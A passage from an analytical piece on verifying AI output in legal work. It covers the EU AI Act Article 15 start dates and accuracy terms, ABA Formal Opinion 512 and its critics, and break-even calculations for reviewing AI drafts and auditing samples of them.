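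These duties do not apply yet. The amending law, published on EUR-Lex in July 2026, starts them on 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by Annex I. Annex III includes the administration of justice, so the article can apply to a tool that helps a judge research the law. It generally does not apply to a law firm's own drafting tool. Most high-risk systems on the market before the start date are covered only if their design later changes significantly, but those meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

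Article 15 sets no minimum accuracy and no method for measuring consistency. It leaves the Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods. The makers of A and B could both declare an accuracy of 80%, and a buyer could not tell the systems apart from that figure alone. "Consistently" could mean that accuracy must not decline over the years or that the same input should give the same result. B would meet only the first requirement. A buyer who needs run-to-run figures should ask for them in the contract.

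The American Bar Association issued guidance for lawyers, Formal Opinion 512, in July 2024. It is advisory, and the states decide what binds their own lawyers. The opinion holds that how much a lawyer must check depends on the tool and the task, which fits the evidence that quality differs by type of work. But it adds that a tool designed for legal practice "may require less independent verification or review", particularly if the lawyer has used it before. The National Law Review calls this guidance on legal tools wrong and notes that Mississippi's bar adopted the same words.

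The criticism is mostly justified. Products built for lawyers have also produced false citations, so being marketed to lawyers is weak evidence that a tool is reliable. The lawyer's experience can be good evidence, but only if she checked the earlier outputs and they were of the same type. If she checked fifty memos and found no errors, that supports a failure rate below about 6%. Memos she sent out without checking aren't evidence of reliability, even if nobody complained.

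### Human work and the cost of checking

A lawyer might fairly object that nobody requires 300 clean memos from a junior associate, whose work also varies. The alternative to an AI system is the firm's present way of working, which has its own undetected errors. Lijo proposes auditing finished work done with and without AI, using auditors who don't know which is which, and comparing both the time taken and the errors that remain.

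The comparison then gives a break-even time for fixing an error. If a tool saves 18 minutes per task but lets through three extra errors per hundred tasks, it is worthwhile when an error takes less than 600 minutes to fix (18/0.03). Lijo applies this to the consultants who worked on the task outside GPT-4's ability. Those with GPT-4 and an overview of how to write prompts saved 11.5 minutes and gave a wrong answer 24.5 percentage points more often than those without AI. GPT-4 was therefore worth using on that task only if a wrong answer took less than about 47 minutes to fix.

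But equal error rates do not always mean equal risk. Fifty lawyers will have different misconceptions, so a colleague may notice one of them. If all fifty use the same stable system, it can put the same wrong rule into every affected file, and lawyers who compare notes will find that their answers agree. This is a reason to check a stable system more thoroughly at the start than one would check a new associate, and less often once its failures are known.

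Checking can also use up most of the time that AI saves. In OpenAI's GDPval test of professional tasks, experts needed 404 minutes on average to do a task and 109 minutes to review an AI version. Lijo calculates that if experts review every output, work with GPT-5 can be at most 3.6 times as fast, even if every draft is perfect. If they redo every draft that isn't rated better than an expert's own work, the work is only 1.12 times as fast. Newer models produce more usable drafts, but that doesn't raise the upper limit much, because the limit depends almost entirely on review time.

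For the firm with 10,000 outputs, full review would take 4,500 hours a year at the checking times assumed earlier. An audit of 500 outputs would take about 317 hours. If it showed that explanations fail 2% of the time, the firm could stop reviewing them and save 1,000 hours, but would spend about 240 hours dealing with the 120 errors that would get through. The audit would save more time than it took, even if lawyers still had to review every draft and memo.
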